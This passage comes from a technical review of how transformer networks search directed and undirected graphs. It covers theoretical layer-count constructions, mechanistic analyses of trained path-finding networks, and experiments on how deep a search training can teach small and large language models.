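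In the six-node graph, suppose the trace so far is A, B, D, B. The forward head gives D a score of $1-1=0$, so B has no unvisited successor. The moves that touch B are A→B, B→D and D→B, and the backtracking head computes $(A-B)+(B-D)+(D-B) = A-B$. The trip to D and back cancels, leaving a positive score only on A, the node from which the search first entered B. The network weights forward scores more heavily than backtracking scores, so it backtracks only when no unvisited successor exists. The search returns to A and then visits C, E and F, taking seven moves in total to reach a goal three edges from the start.

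The vectors have $4N+3$ numbers each. Ma and Sojoudi argue that they can't be much shorter if the search is to be exact, because there are $2^N$ possible sets of visited nodes, and a network that has to check membership in any of them needs about $N$ bits to tell them apart. Their network's $Hdp$ is of order $N\log N$, which is within a logarithmic factor of that. Neither layer needs to attend to later tokens, so the network would also work under a causal mask.

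### Each further layer doubles the radius

A two-layer network searches only by writing its search out. To look ahead within a forward pass, Ma and Sojoudi add layers that compute reachable sets, and they prove that for every $k \ge 3$ a $k$-layer transformer can look ahead

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. At each move, the network checks which unvisited successors of the current node are within $L-1$ steps of the goal. If there are any, it moves to the first of them in a fixed order. Otherwise it makes the ordinary depth-first move.

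| Layer | What it computes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pairs up the ends of each edge and copies the goal to every position |
| 2 | For both ends of each edge, the nodes within one step; also the two depth-first scores |
| 3 to $k-1$ | Doubles the radius of all these sets, once per layer |
| $k$ | Checks which unvisited successors of the current node have the goal in their sets |

Each edge u→v thus keeps a set for u and a set for v. In a doubling layer, a head at edge $e$ uses its stored set $S_e$ as the query. It matches this against the start node $a$ of every edge $f$ in the prompt, and adds up the sets it finds there:

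$$S_e \leftarrow S_e + \sum_{f = (a \to b)} S_e[a]\, S_f$$

This is the matrix product from before, with edges in place of nodes. The sets for the far ends follow the same rule. After $k-3$ doublings the sets have radius $2^{k-3}$. Each successor is one step from the current node, so the network's lookahead is $2^{k-3}+1$ steps.

In the six-node graph, C is two steps from F. A three-layer network has $L=2$, so it only checks for successors within one step of the goal. It finds none and moves to B, the first successor in the fixed order. A four-layer network has $L=3$ and moves to C.

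In the same example, $L$ isn't quite the same as lookahead as Saparov and colleagues define it. Their definition gives this graph a lookahead of 2, because the wrong branch ends after two edges and a search could then pick C by elimination. The three-layer network also has $L=2$, but it picks B because its test can only confirm that a branch leads to the goal, not rule one out. The sets could be used to rule out a branch, since a set that stays the same after a doubling is complete, but the construction doesn't do this. On star graphs the two measures agree because all branches have the same length.

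| Lookahead | Layers in Ma and Sojoudi's construction | Layers at one step per layer | Bits per number for 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | about 9 | about 150 |
| 65 | 9 | about 65 | about 1,320 |
| 257 | 11 | about 257 | about 5,360 |

The last column follows from a worst-case bound in Ma and Sojoudi's appendix. The network never resets its sets to zeros and ones, so their entries count routes. Each doubling of the distance roughly squares the largest possible count, so the number of bits grows in proportion to the distance. The theorem gives the precision as order $\log N$ for fixed $k$, which hides a factor of $2^{k-3}$. With 1,024 nodes and 11 layers, one position's two sets alone could take about ten times as many bits as the adjacency matrix of the whole graph.

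These large numbers look avoidable. Merrill and Sabharwal reset every value to 0 or 1 after each doubling, and Ma and Sojoudi do the same in their last layer. Doing it in every layer would keep the numbers small but would probably require some extra coordinates.

The theorem has three other conditions. The vectors' length grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and the proof uses 19 numbers per node, or about 19,500 for 1,024 nodes. After the first layer, the heads use plain dot products as attention weights, without softmax. Attention has no causal mask, because an edge must be able to read edges that come later in the list.

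Ma and Sojoudi note that the test gives only a yes or no for each successor, so it doesn't choose the shortest path. With edges U→V, U→G and V→G, goal G and $L=2$, both V and G pass the test. If V comes first in the order, the network goes from U to G in two moves instead of one.

They also work out how many moves a stronger rule would need, one that always picks the successor closest to the goal. They don't claim that their network implements it. In the worst case, the goal lies just beyond the horizon and the search first walks to the end of a long wrong branch. The ratio of the shortest distance to the number of moves is then

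$$\frac{L+1}{2n-L-3},$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes within reach of the start. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $L=9$, the search makes 199 moves for every one it needs. With $L=257$ it still makes almost seven.

Ma and Sojoudi's learning result covers only the two-layer network. Training adjusts only what the second layer's heads attend to, while the first layer and the parts of the second that determine what its heads copy stay fixed. The training data consist of one small graph under every possible renaming of its nodes. They prove that, from suitable initial weights, the network's error falls towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the trained network chose a valid move in all 64,325 test positions from 300 random graphs. They set the weights of the layers that double the radius by hand and prove no comparable result for them.

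### Why undirected graphs are easier

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) sorts graph tasks by how large a transformer needs to be to solve them. In its results, $N$ is the total number of nodes and edges, and $\epsilon$ is any small positive constant.

| Class | Examples | Layers | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Counting nodes, checking whether an edge exists | 1 | Of the order of $\log N$ |
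| Parallelizable | Connectivity in undirected graphs, finding a cycle | Of the order of $\log N$ | $N^{\epsilon}$ with many blank tokens, or $N^{1/2+\epsilon}$ with none |
| Search | Reachability in directed graphs, shortest path | Of the order of $\log N$ | $N^{1/2+\epsilon}$ with no blank tokens |

Path-finding with directed edges belongs to the search class because two connected nodes can have quite different reachable sets. In the six-node graph, A reaches every node and D reaches only itself. In an undirected graph, all nodes in a connected component have the same reachable set, so a network doesn't have to store the set at every node. It can give each component a single label and merge components step by step, so each node again stores only a pointer-sized label.

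In 2024 it was an open question whether a transformer could also solve directed reachability with short vectors if it had enough blank tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction seems to show that it can, since it uses vectors of fixed length and $n^3$ blank tokens. The construction assumes a slightly different model of a transformer from the one in the original question, for example in how attention splits its weight, but none of the differences looks like an obstacle.

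Vectors of length $N^{1/2+\epsilon}$ would be much shorter than Ma and Sojoudi's on a sparse graph, but the layer count in that result omits a large factor. The proof turns a protocol for many communicating machines into a transformer, and each round of communication takes more layers as the vector length approaches $\sqrt{N}$. At a length of $N^{0.7}$, the factor is at least 25, not counting constants that the proof doesn't specify, whereas Ma and Sojoudi need one layer per doubling.

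Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues also show that a causally masked transformer can imitate an unmasked one with the same number of layers if it gets enough blank tokens. The number needed is on the order of the layer count times the length of the original text. Roughly, each layer gets a new stretch of blank tokens that can attend to the whole previous stretch. This is practical for Ma and Sojoudi's network. A list of 2,000 edges takes 6,000 tokens in their format, so 11 layers would need about 66,000 blank tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's network at 1,024 nodes would need about 40 billion.

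Transformers of practical width probably cannot use far fewer layers, for the same reason as in pointer chasing. A much shallower transformer for any parallelizable task would refute the conjecture about telling one ring of nodes from two. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues prove this for networks in which the number of heads times the vector length grows no faster than $N^{\epsilon}$, for some $\epsilon$ below 1, and the number of blank tokens grows no faster than a power of $N$. The limit also applies to directed reachability, since an undirected graph is a directed graph in which every edge runs both ways. If the conjecture holds, Merrill and Sabharwal's depth is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible. Ma and Sojoudi's vectors have 19 numbers per node, which is too many to meet the condition when each node has only a few edges, so the conjecture does not imply that their network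 needs logarithmic depth on such graphs.

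## What small trained networks were found to compute

Ma and Sojoudi set up a search by hand. To learn which search training produces, researchers have to train a network on path-finding and work out what each layer does. Two studies did this in detail and found different searches.

### Climbing a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer to find paths in trees, where every node except the root has exactly one parent. Backward chaining from the goal therefore follows a single chain, as on a star graph. Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. The prompt listed the 15 edges, then the goal (always a leaf, a node without children), then the root, and the network had to write the path from root to goal. The network had six layers with one head each, vectors of length 128 and a causal mask. After training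 on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

Layer 1 pairs up the ends of each edge, as in the constructions. Brinkmann and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from the network's vectors. After layer 1, a probe could identify the whole edge from its second token with an F1 score (an accuracy measure, maximum 1) of 1.00, up from 0.11 before the layer. The score at the first token was only 0.19, because the causal mask prevents that token from attending to the second.

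Layer 1 also copies the goal to the final position. In each later layer, a "deduction head" finds the edge that ends at the current node and copies the node where that edge starts. Five layers remain after the first, so at the final position the model can trace the path back five edges from the goal.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, which swaps parts of the computation that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is right. If the head in layer $\ell$ fetches the node $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal, its output should be the same for any two trees that share that node. So they replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on another such tree and measured the change in performance. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, swaps in the first four layers were still harmless, but swaps in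 the last two made the network confidently wrong, so the heads in those two layers must do something else on longer paths.

### Sub-paths prepared in advance

One of the trees that Brinkmann and colleagues display has the root 9 and the goal 11, joined by the path 9→1→5→13→15→0→6→12→10→11. The other branch is 9→7→8→14→4→3→2. The network must choose between 1 and 7, but plain climbing doesn't get far enough:

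| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node reached at the final position | 11 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 15 |

After six layers the search is at node 15, still three edges short of node 1.

The network covers such gaps with positions whose content isn't needed for the answer, such as the commas between edges, or the first token of an edge once layer 1 has copied its content to the second. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. In layer 1, a register token copies some node from the edge list, then climbs from it in later layers, just as the final position climbs from the goal. The goal comes after the edge list, so the causal mask hides it from these positions. Their starting nodes depend mostly on their place in the text. Position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. Node names are random, so node 6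 can be almost anywhere in the tree.

In the last two layers, the final position copies sub-paths that overlap with its own. Suppose that in the example one register token started at node 6 and another at node 13. After layer 4, the final position has reached 6, the first register token holds 6, 0, 15 and 13, and the second holds 13, 5, 1 and 9. The final position can copy the first sub-path in layer 5 and the second in layer 6, which takes it to the root and identifies 1 as the next node.

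At best, this scheme could climb ten edges in six layers. Plain climbing would cover three edges by layer 4, a sub-path would add three more in layer 5, and a second sub-path, which a register token has extended in the meantime, would add four in layer 6. Each sub-path would have to start where the previous one ends. Since the starting nodes are arbitrary, the actual reach must vary from tree to tree.

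Two tests support this account. A probe could read the expected sub-paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues also replaced the register tokens' vectors after layer 4 with vectors from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five edges, but it clearly hurt performance beyond that. Five climbs should be enough even for a goal six edges away, because the node five edges above that goal is the next step. The final layers apparently don't use the full reach of plain climbing.

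The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled lists. In a leaf-first list, the edge above each edge comes later, so the causal mask prevents the lower edge's tokens from attending to it. Only positions near the end of the list can attend to most of the tree. This may be why the register tokens that Brinkmann and colleagues illustrate are there, and the network might divide the computation differently among positions when the edges are in another order. They report from preliminary observations that it then uses similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

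### A rule for dead ends

The network kept some of its ability on long paths after the register tokens were swapped, because it also has a fallback. The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its end node and raises the score of its start node. A leaf elsewhere in the tree therefore loses score, while a child of the current node doesn't, since the heads skip the edge leading to it. The child also gains score if it has children of its own, so the network favours children that aren't dead ends. Probes could not read the current node's children from the final position after layer 4, but they could after layer 6, with an F1 score of 0.98.

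This rule is useful on these trees because long paths have few forks. A tree with 16 nodes has 15 edges, so a path of 12 edges leaves only three for wrong turns, and most nodes on the path have no fork. No choice in these trees has a lookahead above 7, since two separate branches of eight edges would need 17 nodes. In the example, the path has nine edges, but the lookahead is 6, the length of the wrong branch. High accuracy on long paths therefore doesn't show that the network merges sub-paths reliably, and the trees are too small to distinguish a lookahead that grows by one step per layer from one that doubles with each layer.

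*Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers*, a summary by members of the same team, describes the register tokens as a way of using parallel computation to make up for limited serial computation. A commenter on that post argued that the result has limited implications for language models, because a network trained only on path-finding can devote every layer to the search, while in a model that also has to do many other things, other tasks compete for the same layers.

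### Graphs that require search

Saparov and colleagues tested much longer lookaheads. Their network also had six layers with one head each, but no causal mask, and its input of 128 tokens had room for graphs of up to 41 nodes. Each token's vector had separate slots for every node name and every position. That takes at least 169 numbers, so there was enough room to store one bit per node. They generated new training graphs continuously, 883 million in total, from one of three distributions:

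- In the naive distribution, the nodes stand in a line and every edge points to the right. Each node gets between one and four randomly chosen parents.
- The star distribution consists of star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of branches.
- In the balanced distribution, every lookahead is equally common. The generator first builds a chain of $L$ edges from start to goal and adds other branches of $L$ or $L+1$ edges. If these were the whole graph, the start would always be the only node without a parent, and a network could use that as a shortcut. So the generator adds a chain that leads into the start, plus extra nodes with random links, as far as the size limit allows.

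The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new graphs, with lookaheads taken from the balanced distribution.

| Trained on | Naive graphs | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 49 |

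The naive network failed at lookaheads of 5 or more because its training data contained almost no such cases. Its accuracy rose with lookahead after that only because guessing got easier. Three branches of 14 edges need 43 nodes, more than a graph can have, so beyond lookahead 13 a graph has room for only two full-length branches, and a guess between them is right about half the time.

At lookahead 20, the start node and the two branches use all 41 nodes, leaving none for the additions that remove shortcuts. The hardest balanced graphs are therefore plain star graphs with two branches. This explains why the network trained on stars got 100% at lookahead 20 but 92% at lookahead 19, where the generator can still add one or two nodes.

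These results rule out one-step-per-layer search. On a star graph with lookahead 20, the first node of the path is 19 edges from the goal. After layer 1 pairs up the edges, five layers are left, so a search from one end covers five edges and a search from both ends covers ten. Brinkmann and colleagues' scheme would cover about ten at best. The network was right 97% of the time, so it must have joined longer stretches than that.

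### Reconstructing the search

To see how, Saparov and colleagues wrote a program that reconstructs the computation behind a single answer:

1. It sets each attention weight to zero, and then to a large value, and records which changes lower the score of the network's answer or disturb other important weights in a later layer. Six layers of 128 by 128 weights make 98,304 weights per input.
2. For each important weight, it replaces one node name in the input with an unused name, or blanks out one position, and checks whether the match between query and key changes. This shows which parts of the input the lookup depends on.
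3. Starting from layer 1, it keeps a lookup only if earlier lookups could have brought the required information to both tokens. It then drops every lookup that has no route to the output.

They tested the path-merging hypothesis. The program classifies each remaining lookup as either joining the reachable sets of two nodes or copying from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, and discards any that do neither. An input counts as explained if, for every node on the correct path, an unbroken sequence of merges leads from that node's token to the final token.

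Path merging explained 92% to 99% of inputs for the balanced network at each lookahead from 1 to 19, with 100 inputs per lookahead. It explained 5% or less for an untrained network, so the program doesn't find path merging in every transformer.

The distances of the merges are the clearest sign of doubling. On 100 graphs with lookahead 9, nodes on the path mostly copied from the node one step before them in layers 1 and 2, two steps before them in layer 3 and four steps before them in layer 4. These distances add up to 8, the distance from the first node of the path to the goal. Each node in this network collects the nodes that lead to it, so the search runs backward. The distances also match the start of the sequence that Sanford and colleagues found in their pointer-chasing network.

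The results were less clear for the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, where layers 1 and 4 seemed to search backward and layers 2 and 3 forward. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the random initial weights, but the two networks also had different training data, so comparing them can't show whether the initial weights caused the difference.

### What the reconstruction can miss

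The share of explained inputs is weaker evidence than it looks. In Saparov and colleagues' results, it stays high even where the networks fail:

| Trained on | Lookahead | Correct answers | Explained by path merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, up to 20 | 19 | 98% | 92% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 12 | 100% | 99% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 17 | 53% | 87% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 19 | 50% | 84% |
| Naive | 5 | 26% | 88% |
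| Naive | 7 | 33% | 78% |

At lookahead 5, the naive network gave the right answer for about a quarter of inputs, but the program identified path merging in 88% of inputs. So for at least about 60% of inputs, the network merged paths and still gave the wrong answer. The criterion tests whether information about the correct path reaches the final token, but not whether the network can then distinguish the correct branch from the others.

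The criterion also doesn't require doubling, because a merge that adds a single edge to a set counts as much as one that joins two large sets. Saparov and colleagues therefore counted how many merges were "maximal", meaning they joined the largest sets available at that layer. In the balanced network, 69% to 86% of merges were maximal, and the share tended to rise with the lookahead. They attribute the shortfall to the lack of any reward for larger merges, since six layers are more than enough for the lookaheads that fit in 41 nodes.

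They use the same explanation for the network trained on lookaheads up to 12. It solved lookaheads of 13 and 14 with 99% and 96% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 84%, 67% and 53% at 15, 16 and 17. A network that doubled every set in every layer should have handled lookaheads of 15 to 17 too. The gradual drop suggests that the search reaches further in some graphs than in others, as one would expect if some merges are smaller than they could be.

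The program discards every lookup that fits neither of its two categories, so it can't discover a different algorithm that runs alongside path merging. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics may exist. They also report no run with only the kept lookups active, which would show whether those lookups are enough to produce the answer. Brinkmann and colleagues' swaps come closer to such a test, because they would have damaged the output if the hypothesis had been wrong. The best evidence for path merging in the larger study is therefore the 19 edges covered in six layers, together with the merge distances of 1, 1, 2 and 4.

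### Larger graphs and larger networks

Training succeeded on graphs of 41 nodes but became less reliable on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs with maximum sizes from 8 to 50 nodes, using 14 random seeds per size and 236 million examples per run. The fraction of seeds that reached 99.5% training accuracy fell towards zero as the graphs grew.

Training usually didn't find weights that perform the search, even though such weights exist. The number of layers can't be the reason, because a graph with 50 nodes has a lookahead of at most 24, and a network that doubles the distance covered at each layer can trace the 23 edges from the goal to the first node in about six layers.

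More parameters didn't help either. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, Saparov and colleagues compared networks with 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters, using four seeds for each size. The larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to leave it and solve the task. Networks with a causal mask and the position encoding common in current language models had the same difficulty, as did networks that received the edges as sentences like "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

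Saparov and colleagues conclude from this that larger models trained in the standard way will not learn to search robustly. The experiments support a narrower claim. The researchers describe this comparison as increasing vector length, so it provides little evidence about adding layers, and the largest network was tiny compared with language models. They also acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently and that curriculum training, which starts with easier examples, might help.

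### Writing the search out

In two further experiments, Saparov and colleagues let the search run over many forward passes. In the first, the network was given the graph and the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far, and had to predict the next one. Three-layer networks learned this at every graph size they tried, which fits Ma and Sojoudi's result that two layers are enough in principle. But training still got harder as the graphs grew. On graphs with up to 35 nodes, larger networks learned from fewer examples but needed more computation in total.

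Backtracking has the same data problem as lookahead. Random graphs rarely require the search to back up far, so the network doesn't learn to do it. When Saparov and colleagues inserted random padding between the visited nodes, a seven-layer network learned to back up over longer distances. The padding didn't solve the problem with larger graphs, because the scaling experiments already included every backtracking distance equally often.

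The second experiment split each step of the search in two. The network first selected a visited node that still had an unvisited child, then named one of that node's unvisited children. Four-layer networks did well at selecting the node but poorly at naming the child when graphs were large. This is surprising because naming the child only requires finding an edge from a given node and ruling out the nodes already visited.

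*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports a better outcome for a related task, deciding whether one node can reach another in random loop-free graphs of 5 to 35 nodes. The network was perfectly accurate at every size when it had a written scratchpad whose length grows in proportion to $|E| \log |V|$, where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $|V|$ the number of nodes. Without the scratchpad, it did no better than chance. The graphs were smaller than the largest ones in Saparov and colleagues' experiments, and the scratchpad may also have broken the search into easier steps.

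### Further evidence for merging, and a different method

The strongest later support for merging comes from Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Their networks receive an undirected graph as an adjacency matrix, with one token per node, and must output whether a path connects each pair of nodes. Ye, Fu and colleagues prove that $L$ layers of a simplified transformer, in which each layer appends its output to the vectors instead of adding it, can handle every graph with a diameter of up to $3^L$.

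The radius triples instead of doubling because the edges run both ways. Suppose each node has a set of all nodes within $r$ steps of it. If the sets of $x$ and $y$ overlap, the two nodes are at most $2r$ steps apart, so adding $y$'s set to $x$'s extends the radius to as much as $3r$.

Ye and colleagues also prove that a network with $L$ layers and nonnegative weights can search at most $3^L$ steps, and their trained networks matched this limit. Two-layer networks on graphs of 24 nodes were reliable (at least 99% accurate) only for pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks on graphs of 64 nodes only up to 27. This is evidence that training can find a search whose reach grows exponentially with depth. However, the task makes such a search easier to find, because every pair of nodes has its own scored answer and layer 1 doesn't have to pair up edges.

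The same study shows that training can easily fail to produce that search. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 nodes was almost perfect on new random graphs. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, it almost never got the whole answer right, although no two connected nodes are more than nine steps apart. Ye and colleagues attribute this failure to a shortcut, in which the model predicts that two nodes are connected whenever both have many edges. In their analysis, training graphs with a diameter of up to $3^L$ weaken the shortcut, and graphs with larger diameters strengthen it. When they removed the larger-diameter graphs from training, both the simplified and the standard networks learned to search.

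That result complements the failure of Saparov and colleagues' naive network, which was trained on too few long searches, not too many. Together they suggest that training data should include searches as long as the layers can handle, but no longer. This doesn't explain why eight-layer networks failed on graphs of 50 nodes, where all lookaheads were well within what eight layers could reach by doubling.

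*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks* (2025) is a small test of merging on chains where the order of the facts matters. A three-layer network solved three-step problems perfectly, one step more than it could with one lookup per layer. Accuracy fell to 46.1% at four steps and 25.1% at five. The paper's theory predicts that three layers can solve four steps only for certain orders, such as when the third fact comes after both the second and the fourth. In layer 2, the position of the third fact can then combine all three facts while the final position follows the first fact. In layer 3, the final position uses the combined facts to complete the remaining three steps. A random order meets this condition a third of the time, so 46.1% is roughly what to expect from a network that solves those cases and sometimes guesses right on the others.

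*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) also reports merging in networks with a causal mask, but in a looser sense. The networks gradually combine tokens into the parts of the graph that matter for the answer, and they memorise structures from training. This is consistent with path merging but does not show that each node stores a set of reachable nodes.

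Other trained networks don't appear to search step by step. In *Spectral Journey* (2025), a transformer trained to predict shortest paths chose the next edge by comparing distances between vectors that represent edges. The paper contrasts this with the layer-by-layer climbing that Brinkmann and colleagues found, and cites earlier work in which a network on loop-free directed graphs did something similar with vectors for nodes. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) proposes a related explanation for why its networks learned almost perfectly which nodes of a grid are connected but failed to generalise on separate chains. A grid fits into a few dimensions so that a node's coordinates indicate which nodes it can reach, and the paper suggests that disconnected chains have no such simple layout. With such a layout, one comparison can replace a long search, as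 with the star graph that Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks memorised.

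## Which search depths training reaches

Saparov and colleagues' eight-layer networks often failed on graphs of up to 50 nodes, although an eight-layer network with suitable weights could search them. A network's capacity is the greatest lookahead it could handle with the best possible weights. Discovery, a term from Xu and colleagues, is whether training finds such weights. Reported search depths range from zero to 256 steps, mostly because the training problems differ. The number of layers explains little of the variation.

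### Chance-level results on star graphs

In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to write out the whole path from the centre of a star graph to the goal. Each experiment used 200,000 graphs of one shape, each with random node names and a shuffled edge list. They trained a small transformer and a Mamba network from scratch and fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 large. All three learned their training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with $d$ branches, they wrote the correct path about $1/d$ of the time, no better than picking a branch at random. Training the models that took less compute for up to 500 passes through the data didn't help.

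Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the standard practice of showing a model the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict each later one. This lets the model find every node after the first with a single lookup, a shortcut they call the Clever Hans cheat. To check that the models relied on this shortcut, they inserted a random exit as the first node. The models almost always followed that branch to its end, whatever the goal was.

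That leaves the first node as the only token that searching helps predict, and only a fully correct search helps. Suppose the correct search chains $l$ lookups, and the network could use any of $|\mathcal{C}|$ candidate operations at each step. One wrong operation sends the search to an arbitrary part of the graph, so only one of the $|\mathcal{C}|^l$ combinations does better than chance. With ten candidates, that is one in 10,000 for four steps and one in ten billion for ten steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan use this to prove that learning takes exponential time, but their proof assumes that training gets no signal from partly correct chains.

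*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) makes the related argument that once a network has perfected the cheat, finding the right path is at least as hard as learning parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is hard to learn because every bit matters, and knowing all but one of them gives no information about the answer. Similarly, if two branches of a star graph swap the far ends of their edges at any one level, the goal moves to the other branch and the answer changes.

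Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, also attributes the failure to excess supervision and presents several ways to train causally masked models to solve the task. But the later nodes can't be the whole problem, because in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' own test on star graphs given in the prompt, the first node was hard to learn even in isolation.

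### Training on one depth at a time

Xu and colleagues trained their networks to output only the first node of the path, so the cheat is impossible. Each network trained on star graphs that all had the same number of branches $k$ (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10) and the same branch length $m$. They started at $m=3$ and raised $m$ until training failed, returning to the original weights each time so that a network couldn't build on what it learned at a smaller $m$.

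Since guessing is right more often when there are fewer branches, they convert accuracy into a skill score:

$$\text{Skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Skill is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect performance, so an accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model counts as able to plan at depth $m$ if, for at least one of the five values of $k$, the probability of doing at least as well by guessing is at most 1 in 100,000. On 100 test graphs, this takes 26 correct answers with ten branches and 72 with two.

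The table shows the deepest graphs that each model learned to search. The layer counts for the Qwen models come from Alibaba's published configurations. OpenAI hasn't published a layer count for GPT-4o.

| Model | Layers | Training graphs | Deepest $m$ learned | Values of $k$ solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, from scratch | 8 | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 10,000 | 3 | all five |
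| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 2,000 | 4 | all five |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

Limited capacity can't explain these numbers. A graph with $m=4$ needs three dependent lookups, so even a search that takes one step per layer solves it in four layers. The small transformer had eight layers and still failed. Xu and colleagues also tried 16 and 32 layers, up to eight heads and vectors of up to 512 numbers, and none of these networks learned $m=4$. The widest ones even solved fewer of the $m=3$ graphs.

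Training curves show that a network first learns to name any neighbour of the start, which brings its accuracy to $1/k$. Its accuracy stays there for a while. Then it either jumps to near-perfect accuracy or starts to memorise its training graphs, so its loss keeps falling on those graphs but rises on new ones. With ten branches, the small transformer didn't learn to name a neighbour. All the pretrained models did, so their size helped much more with many branches than with long ones.

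The last column of the table suggests that luck affects the results. Qwen3-32B learned $m=5$ with four and five branches but not with two or three, and GPT-4o failed only with four branches. Since a depth counts as learned after one success in five attempts, more attempts at each depth could raise some of the maximum depths.

The small number of training graphs is a more serious limitation. A network can memorise 100,000 fixed graphs, whereas Saparov and colleagues generated new ones throughout training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the maximum search depth, but they think this is unlikely because skill drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 when $m$ increases by one. GPT-4o can hardly have learned a five-step search from 100 examples. It probably knew most of the method already, since before fine-tuning its average skill was 0.68 at $m=3$ and above chance at $m=4$.

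OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested the March 2026 version by prompting, with its hidden reasoning switched off. It passed their test up to $m=5$ without examples. With three solved examples in the prompt, it passed up to $m=7$ and failed at $m=8$. Its average skill with the examples was 0.82 at $m=5$ and 0.63 at $m=6$.

These limits are probably too low, because the test is strict and each result is based on 100 graphs. At $m=6$ without examples, GPT-5.4 failed the test, but its skill was positive for all five values of $k$, between 0.10 and 0.23. This corresponds to about 207 correct answers in 500, more than seven standard deviations above the 138 or so expected from guessing. So GPT-5.4 had some ability to look six steps ahead even without examples.

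### What the models had learned

Models often worked at greater depths than they had trained on. Xu and colleagues took each model from the hardest setting it had learned and tested it on graphs from $m=3$ to $m=10$. All of them were nearly perfect up to their training depth. Qwen2.5-7B went no further, while Qwen3-32B stayed above chance for three more steps. GPT-4o managed four more steps, to nine, according to the paper's main text, though the abstract gives a maximum of eight. So GPT-4o did better on six-step graphs after training on five-step graphs than after training on six-step graphs. It has the capacity for six-step search but failed to learn it from six-step graphs.

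When the models made mistakes at greater depths, they often named a node on the correct branch but too close to the goal, rather than a wrong exit, as if the backward search had stopped early. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model finds the right branch but can't complete all the steps.

Qwen2.5-7B's error has a simpler explanation. The model trained at $m=3$, the shallowest depth in the test, where the answer is always the node two steps before the goal. A model that always names that node would be perfect at $m=3$ and would make this same error on longer branches. This can't explain the results of Qwen3-32B or GPT-4o, which were right at several depths and so must adjust the number of steps to the graph.

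In the small transformer, Xu and colleagues measured the share of the final token's attention to the edge list that fell on the edges of the correct path. In the networks that failed at $m=4$, the share was almost exactly $1/k$ with $k$ branches, so these networks attended to all branches equally. In the networks that solved $m=3$ with three or more branches, it was much higher. With four and five branches, earlier layers attended to the goal and later ones to edges progressively closer to the start. With two branches, the share stayed near one half even in the successful network, perhaps because that network used elimination instead.

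This is good evidence of backward chaining, but it doesn't show whether the search advances one step per layer or doubles its reach with each layer. At $m=3$ the search needs only two lookups, which take the same number of layers with either method. The measure also covers only the final token, so it would miss any sub-paths computed at other positions.

Two control experiments confirm that the search is easy to learn when training includes the intermediate steps. In one, the models learned to write the nodes from the goal back to the first node as a chain of thought. After about 20 training updates, all four Qwen models had a skill of at least 0.99 at $m=20$, the longest branch tested. The small transformer averaged 0.78 at that length because it failed completely with ten branches.

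In the other control, Xu and colleagues started with the written chain and removed its tokens one at a time, beginning at the goal, until only the answer was left. With two branches, the small transformer then solved $m=6$ perfectly in a single forward pass, twice the depth it had reached when trained on the answer alone. With three or more branches, it still failed at $m=4$ and above. Xu and colleagues attribute those failures to limited capacity, but the experiment can't rule out that training again failed to find weights that would work.

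### Raising the depth in small steps

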